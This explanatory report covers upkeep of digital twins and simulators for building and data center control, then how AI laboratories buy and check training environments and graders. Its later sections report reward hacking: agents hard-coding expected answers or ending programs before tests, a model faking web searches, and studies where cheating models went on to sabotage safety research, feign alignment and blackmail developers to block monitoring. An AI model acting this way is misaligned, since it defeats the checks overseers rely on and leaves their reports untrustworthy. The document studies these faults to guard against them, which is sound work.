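Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy that has set the airflow in one of its data center regions since 2021. Meta trained the policy in a physics-based simulator of the buildings, using recorded conditions and some that had not yet occurred. Meta (2022) had described the simulator as a way to test control policies without risking a power loss at a live site. On average, the policy cut supply fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4%, and temperatures stayed within limits. Meta reported these results itself, and fans are only part of a cooling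 system. Meta doesn't explain how it keeps the simulator current, so the results support training in a simulator more than any particular way of maintaining one.

The savings of up to 4.09% reported for DCVerse, the data center twin described earlier, come from simulations in the twin. Zhang and colleagues had calibrated it on historical data, and its average error for the cooling plant's total power was 1.86%. Some of that error probably affects the best policy and the conventional controller equally and cancels out when they are compared. But the best policy consistently chose colder chilled water, so it may have moved the plant into conditions with little historical data. Only a trial in the real data center could settle how much the policy saves. The factory heating controller in Darmstadt, for example, looked cheaper than the old controller in simulation but cost more in use.

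*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports measured savings from an occupied house in Indiana, where each kind of controller ran for a month. Both used a simple model of how the house gains and loses heat. The predictive controller's model stayed fixed, while the reinforcement-learning controller kept updating its own.

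| | Fixed model | Self-updating model |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9%) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3%) |
| Energy saved, also adjusted for indoor temperature | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2%) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9%) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.1°C | 18.3°C |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Savings are measured against a constant thermostat setting, which kept the house at 19.9°C. Much of the saving therefore came from a colder house, and the occupants reported discomfort three times under the self-updating controller. The differences in savings between the two controllers were too small to distinguish from chance.

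The same researchers built the models and the controllers, so this wasn't a handoff between teams. But even people who know a model well can lose its benefits when they apply their method to a new use. These researchers later reused their model-fitting code for summer cooling without tuning it, and the resulting model was too inaccurate to deliver similar savings.

Measured savings can mislead too. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, considered trials that control only some rooms. If a controller lets one room cool down, heat flows in from its neighbors, whose heaters then work harder. In a simulated building, the controlled room's heating bill fell by \$1.83 over five cold days, but the rest of the building's rose by \$1.21, so the true saving was \$0.62. When energy prices change slowly and are the same throughout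 the building,

$$\frac{\text{overestimate}}{\text{true saving}}=\frac{\alpha_{\text{inside}}}{\alpha_{\text{outside}}},$$

where the two $\alpha$ terms measure how easily heat passes from the room to its neighbors and to the outdoors. For a room with no outside walls, the whole apparent saving is an illusion.

Of 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings, 46 covered trials that didn't control the whole building, and none of those explicitly accounted for heat flowing between the controlled and uncontrolled parts. A digital twin of one room can lead to the same mistake, because an optimizer scored only on that room's heating can improve its score by drawing heat from next door.

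Some teams avoid the twin. Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on a data center's operating records. Over 2,000 hours of experiments in the working facility, it saved 14 to 21% of cooling energy without breaking any safety limits. A longer version of the paper, *Data Center Cooling System Optimization* (2025), argues that policies trained in simulators are hardly deployable in real data centers. Meta's pilot is a counterexample, at least for a single airflow setting. A controller trained on records still needs upkeep, because the records, like a twin, describe the plant as it was under the old controller.

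More accurate predictions may not save more energy. The 2026 survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* finds that researchers rarely connect a model's accuracy to the energy it saves, and that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real use. None of these deployments compared a well-maintained twin with a neglected one.

### Automatic and manual refitting

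Suppose a fault in the warehouse vehicle's brakes lowers the friction coefficient $\mu$ by 0.01 a week. If a program refits $\mu$ every night, the predictions stay accurate and no alarm sounds. The vehicle starts braking slightly earlier each week, and nobody inspects the brakes until they fail.

If engineers refit the model by hand every ten weeks, the growing errors reveal the fault. But by the tenth week friction is 0.5, and a stop from 4 m/s takes 1.63 m instead of the predicted 1.36 m. The vehicle overshoots by 27 cm and has only 25 cm of spare room.

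Lucas described the first danger in economic forecasting. When forecasters' predictions erred in the same direction for several periods, they shifted an equation's constant term by the average error. This kept their short-term forecasts accurate, but that accuracy was not evidence that the equation could predict the effects of a new policy.

The house in Indiana provided two more examples. A communication fault could stop a command from reaching the thermostat while the software logged it as carried out. Mulayim and colleagues warn that a self-updating model would then learn from an action that never happened, while a fixed model would be unaffected. They recommend reading the thermostat's setting back before using the data. The updates also pushed the model's coefficient for solar heating below zero, which would mean that sunshine cools the house. The controller still saved energy, which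 Mulayim and colleagues credit to the model's physical structure, so the savings alone wouldn't have revealed the error.

A team can combine the two approaches by letting a program refit the model within limits. The brake engineers might allow any $\mu$ from 0.55 to 0.65 and require an inspection outside that range. They could also keep the original model running beside the updated one. The original's errors would grow as the brakes deteriorated, even while the nightly refits hid that trend in the updated model's errors.

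### Who looks after the model

Somebody has to set those limits, carry out the inspections and pay for both. The National Academies committee recommends investing in and maintaining a twin as an asset, much like the physical system it represents. The committee leaves open who owns a twin and who is responsible for the accuracy of its data, and it warns against expanding the use of twins without guidelines on liability for misuse.

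Upkeep can cost more than it saves. In Indiana, failures of outside software or measuring equipment interrupted the self-updating controller five times, for about seven days in total. Each repair took a doctoral student half a day to two days. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that one day of an engineer's time in the United States could cost over \$1,000, as much as such a controller saves a typical home in several years. A data center with a large energy bill can afford far more upkeep.

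In the warehouse, the brake engineers understand the formula, the planners see the daily data, and the mechanics are the first to know about new tires. If the company pays the engineers only for delivering the model, they have little reason to keep testing it. If the planners maintain it alone, they may be tempted to stop refitting it once it predicts good results for their policy.

A sensible agreement would let the planners' software adjust $\mu$ within limits the engineers set, require the mechanics to log every replacement, and give the engineers a budget for repeat tests. It would also name one person who can take the model out of use, preferably someone the company doesn't judge by the model's predicted savings.

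## Training environments that AI laboratories buy from outside

The brake engineers and the planners work for the same company, so the company can make them share the upkeep of a model. An AI laboratory that buys a training environment may have only a contract with the people who built it, and may want to hide its training plans from them. The laboratory usually buys the grader from them too.

### How an agent learns from a task

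A language-model agent acts through software by running commands, clicking buttons or searching documents. It reads the result of each action and then chooses the next one. In training, the agent attempts the same task many times, and a grader scores each attempt. The full record of an attempt is called a *trajectory*.

One common method, *group relative policy optimization*, compares the attempts with each other. If attempt $i$ receives the score $r_i$, its *advantage* is

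$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score in the group and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. The program makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If all the attempts get the same score, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from the task.

A laboratory needs a steady supply of tasks that its current model solves only some of the time. One person Barber and Denain interviewed suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains just one, such as fixing a bug in a particular version of a program.

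### What laboratories pay

Specialist firms can recruit and supervise many task writers quickly. Barber and Denain's interviews, published early in 2026, give a rough idea of what they charge:

| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | \$200 to \$2,000 |
| An especially complex software task | Up to \$20,000, but rarely |
| A copy of a website | About \$20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About \$300,000 |
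| A contract for one quarter | Often six or seven figures |

Two founders said exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as shared ones. A laboratory that chooses a shared deal may be training on the same tasks as its competitors, so one faulty grader can affect several companies' models.

AI laboratories often spend more on computing to train on a task than on buying it. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the startup Mechanize that a laboratory spends about \$2,400 on computing for each task it trains on. If a \$200 task has a broken grader, the laboratory could therefore waste twelve times the task's price on computing.

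The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. For example, an agent might look up the answer online, or find the fix in a later version of the code that the builders forgot to remove. One founder said that making a grader robust takes many rounds of work. A researcher at a laboratory complained that many sellers use AI to throw together buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training. Several interviewees found managing experts and checking their work harder than recruiting them, partly because contractors may let a language model write the tasks.

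These are the opinions of 18 people, some of whom sell environments. They agree on the main problems, but nobody has published a count of faulty purchased environments.

Sellers have difficulty finding faults in their environments because they often don't know how a laboratory uses them. They can test an environment with publicly available models, but the laboratory may train a stronger, unreleased model that finds a shortcut the others missed. Unless the laboratory reports the shortcut, the seller may keep selling the flawed environment to others.

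### How stale data becomes a habit

Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, described common faults in training environments in a June 2026 guest post for the newsletter Latent Space. In one example, an agent learns to do sales work in a copy of a customer database. When the database is busy, it returns data several minutes old. The agent makes reasonable decisions from this data, loses points for them, and learns to send routine emails instead of updating the sales records.

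An invented example shows how this could happen. The task is to record that a customer has agreed to a meeting, and the agent makes eight attempts:

1. In five attempts, the agent correctly updates the customer's record and then checks it.
2. In four of those five, the database returns the old record. The agent concludes that the update failed and enters it again.
3. The grader finds a duplicate entry and gives each of those four attempts 0. The fifth attempt happens to get fresh data and scores 1.
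4. In the other three attempts, the agent only sends the customer a friendly email. The grader gives each of them 0.5 for keeping in touch.

The average score is 0.31, so the advantages of the five attempts that updated the record add up to −1.6, and those of the three that sent an email add up to +1.6. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to send an email and less likely to update the record. With a working database, all five updates would have scored 1 and training would have favored them.

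After enough rounds, the agent sends an email in nearly every attempt. All the attempts then score 0.5, so the agent learns nothing more from this task. Repairing the database at that point may not help, because the agent rarely tries to update a record and so rarely discovers that updates now work. The store that kept ordering 20 items had the same problem.

The seller could easily miss this fault. An engineer who tests one copy of the environment by hand puts little load on the database and sees fresh data every time. A laboratory that runs thousands of attempts at once creates the load that triggers the fault.

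### Environment or grader

The agent in this example did not cheat. It learned to avoid the correct work because the environment made that work look bad. The grader was right to penalize a duplicate entry, so a stricter grader would not have helped. Auriel W lists faults of both kinds:

| Fault | Where it lies | What the agent may learn |
|---|---|---|
| The environment returns old data after an action | Environment | To avoid the correct procedure |
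| A slow request returns a default value instead of an error | Environment | That the request always works, so it never needs to retry |
| Data from one attempt remain in the next | Environment | From rewards or penalties for things it didn't do |
| The copy has a button that the real product lacks | Environment | To rely on a shortcut that won't exist |
| The data have no typing errors or missing fields | Environment | Habits that fail on real, messy data |
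| The grader checks only whether the tests pass | Grader | To write in the expected answers without fixing the bug |
| The grader rewards closing a support ticket | Grader | To close tickets without solving the problem |
| The grader rounds good and mediocre work to the same score | Grader | Nothing about the difference |

A laboratory can test the copy of the product and the grader separately. To test the copy, it can run the same series of actions there and in the real product, and compare the stored data after each action. Any difference is a fault in the environment. To test the grader, it can have experts judge finished attempts without seeing their scores, then examine the cases where the experts and the grader disagree.

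The first test requires access to the real product, and the product's owner may refuse. Barber and Denain note that Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site. Other companies, including Shopify and Stripe, have formed partnerships with laboratories. These companies understand their own software better than an outside firm that copies it.

### An audit of graders

The best measurements of grader faults come from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 repair tasks on real open-source programs. An agent receives a description of a problem and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Many coding environments work similarly.

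OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair without a function of that name would fail.
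- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't request. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The figure of 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones its model often failed. The faulty tasks in that group alone, about 82, make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI looked for tests that reject correct work but didn't measure how many accept wrong work, which is the fault that lets a model cheat.

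These tasks had already passed a careful inspection. When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems. A task bought for a few hundred dollars has probably been checked less carefully.

In training, a test that is too narrow would penalize correct repairs and reward lucky guesses or memorized details. OpenAI found signs that GPT-5.2 had relied on memory. One task required a parameter called `edit_only` that its description didn't clearly ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the program's release history. An agent trained on such tasks could score higher without getting better at repairing code.

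### What a model learns from cheating

A faulty grader can waste money and also lead a model to misbehave beyond the task being graded. In a November 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in coding environments with exploitable flaws and gave them hints about the flaws. The models learned to cheat, and then also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to accept their developers' aims.

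*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. The training used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected answers, and its instructions mentioned these tricks. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

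The researchers then tested the models in situations unrelated to coding. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague for breaking trading rules. An automated auditor also held conversations designed to bring out bad behavior. Misalignment scores rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. The models that cheated finished with scores between 0.25 and 0.36, where a higher score means more misaligned behavior.

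With an added instruction that cheating was acceptable in this case, the models still cheated, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same, but Jose and Stastny cite another replication, with different models, in which the instruction had no measurable benefit.

Jose and Stastny tried to protect a model from the effects of a faulty environment by first training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model's answers to questions then reflected this view, even under pressure. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without the documents.

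To guard against cheating, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught the model gpt-oss-20b a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations, before training it in exploitable coding environments. When the model was trained in these environments without first learning the rules, its rate of cheating on one set of new coding tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Models that had learned the rules still learned to cheat on coding tasks, even when part of the training continued to reward following the rules. They cheated less than the original model on written tasks unlike those in training, but automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating on code.

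Researchers chose exploitable environments for these experiments, and Jose and Stastny also told the model how to cheat. A purchased environment with an occasional flaw may do much less damage. The effect also varies with the environment. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 small and medium-sized models in three environments and found that larger models learned less harmful behavior in some environments and more in others. Details such as the role assigned to the model and hints that it could game the task explained the reversal. Most safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would learn harmful behavior.

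Cheating can also spread through the worked examples that laboratories produce in these environments and use for training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found, in a small test environment, that even a trace of cheating in such examples could lead an otherwise resistant model to cheat during later reinforcement learning. A grader that accepts a few false solutions could therefore do harm even if a laboratory never uses the environment for reinforcement learning.

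Some habits that models learn in training remain after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a form of reward hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The researchers still found this in about 35 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4. The habit could have come from OpenAI's own training environments as easily as from a purchased one.

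### When a language model plays the software

Instead of building a copy of a program, a laboratory can have another language model simulate it. For example, when the agent requests a customer's record, the second model makes up a plausible one. This is quick and cheap, and has produced useful agents.

Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, compared the two approaches on office tasks that involve several programs, such as a calendar and email. They first trained a small model on worked examples. They then continued with reinforcement learning, either in the real test software or with OpenAI's o4-mini playing the software and grading the result. All the tests used the real software:

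| Training | Success with two programs | Success with three programs |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Reinforcement learning in the real software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with o4-mini | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The agent may have learned more from the software that o4-mini simulated because the explanations were better. When something failed, the real software returned a short, fixed message, while o4-mini might point out that a meeting overlapped with lunch. The differences are only a few points and come from one model and one benchmark, so they may not hold for others.

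*LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025) trained agents only in simulated interfaces and improved their results in separate test environments, including one for websites. *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026) uses a small model to simulate both the tools and the user, arguing that a simulator doesn't need to reproduce the world perfectly. It cites an earlier project in which agents trained with a simulated search engine did about as well as those trained with a real one, or better when a larger model simulated the search engine.

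These successes are surprising because language models are bad at keeping track of the software they imitate. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models from early 2026 on 400 actions in 167 environments. Each model received the complete stored data, the agent's action and the code that handles it, and had to predict the reply and every change to the data. The models got the data right at least 99% of the time when an action changed nothing, but only 10 to 23% of the time when it changed something.

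When the models got the data wrong, their replies often still looked right to the agent. For four of the models, the reply was exactly correct in 50 to 64% of the cases where an action should have changed at least three items and the model got the data wrong. An agent that booked a flight would see a confirmation even though the simulated airline had no correct record of the booking. A grader that checks the record then penalizes a good attempt, while one that checks only the conversation may reward a bad one.

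This test was strict in that it counted a prediction as wrong if any detail was wrong, even a time stamp nobody could have predicted. The models in the main test also could not reason step by step before answering, and newer models may do better. Still, the results suggest using a language model to write replies and an ordinary program to store the data.

Williams and colleagues asked one model to simulate the tools used by OpenAI's coding agent, and another to tell the simulated trajectories from real ones. At first, the second model mistook the simulated trajectory for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could use the original conversation, the actual code, a database of past replies and read-only connections to live services. They were testing realism for safety evaluations and did not train an agent in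 the simulation.

### When a language model plays the user

Many tasks also need a customer or colleague for the agent to talk to. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, rarely seemed unsure, and changed course without complaining when the agent made a mistake. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real people. The best model scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to human users, while people compared with other people scored 93.

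*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulated users on coding and writing tasks and found large differences from real users. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating users. Combining two simulators with different weaknesses helped somewhat.

Both studies measured the simulated users, not agents trained with them. An agent trained with patient, well-organized customers could plausibly cope badly with confused or angry ones, but neither study tested this. Benchmarks that use simulated customers can miss this problem. Li and colleagues also trained agents for customer service and reported large improvements, but a language model again played the customer in their tests, so the results can't show how the agents would do with people.

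### Checking an environment before training

Practitioners have several rules for deciding whether to accept an environment. Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested the first two, and Auriel W the others.

| Practice | What it can catch | What it can miss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second expert solves the task without seeing the answer | Impossible tasks, unclear instructions, tests that are too narrow | Graders that accept wrong work | Opinion |
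| The model passes at least 2 to 3% of attempts | Tasks too hard to learn from | Passes obtained by cheating | Opinion, supported by arithmetic |
| Somebody reads trajectories | Cheating, stale data, missing functions | Rare faults, if the sample is small | Opinion, with some supporting cases |
| No more than 5% of attempts fail because of the environment | Unreliable software | Rare faults that give undeserved rewards | Opinion |

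Tasks need a minimum pass rate because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success, and a group of 128 has a 92% chance. At much lower rates, most groups contain only failures. A task the model never solves may become useful later, but only an expert solving it blind can show that it is possible.

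A blind solution might have exposed the narrow tests in SWE-bench Verified, since an expert who fixed the bug without inventing a function called `get_annotation` would have failed them. Checking can also save money if faults are common. Nobody knows what share of purchased tasks are faulty, but if a sixth were as faulty as those OpenAI found, and training on each one wasted its whole \$2,400 of computing, a check that caught every fault would pay for itself at up to \$400 a task.

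With the two percentages in the table, an agent could learn more from faults in the environment than from the task. Suppose it makes 1,000 attempts at a task that it can honestly solve 2% of the time, and the environment breaks in 5% of them. If half of the broken attempts receive full marks by default, the agent gets 25 undeserved successes and only 19 real ones. If the broken attempts all receive zero instead, the agent loses about one real success in 20, which does much less harm. A laboratory should therefore set a far lower limit for faults that can raise a score. Auriel W also recommends that an environment stop with an error as soon as something breaks, so that the laboratory can discard the attempt.

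A thousand tasks with 64 attempts each produce 64,000 trajectories, so people can read only a sample. They should include many of the highest-scoring attempts, because successful cheating will be among those. If 1% of the successful attempts involve cheating, a reader who checks 100 of them at random has a 63% chance of seeing at least one case. Language models can help with the rest. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have revealed GPT-5.1's calculator trick before release, although this was a single, fairly common behavior in a different setting.

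None of the four practices tests directly for cheating. A laboratory can test for it by running one agent that does nothing and another told to pass by any means, then checking whether either gets a reward. It should also run the environment under the full load of training, which might have exposed the stale database. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained on a version of the environment without the flaws had lower misalignment scores than those that learned to cheat, which gives some empirical support for this extra work.

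No published study has compared models trained on environments that passed these checks with models trained on environments that didn't. A laboratory could make the comparison by splitting a purchase at random, checking and repairing only one half, and training a small model on each. It would then test both models in the real products.

Some faults will appear only once training starts, so the contract should specify who repairs them and how quickly. If the laboratory does not want to show the seller its model's trajectories, it can usually send a short list of actions that reproduces the fault. This shows the seller what to fix and reveals very little about the model.
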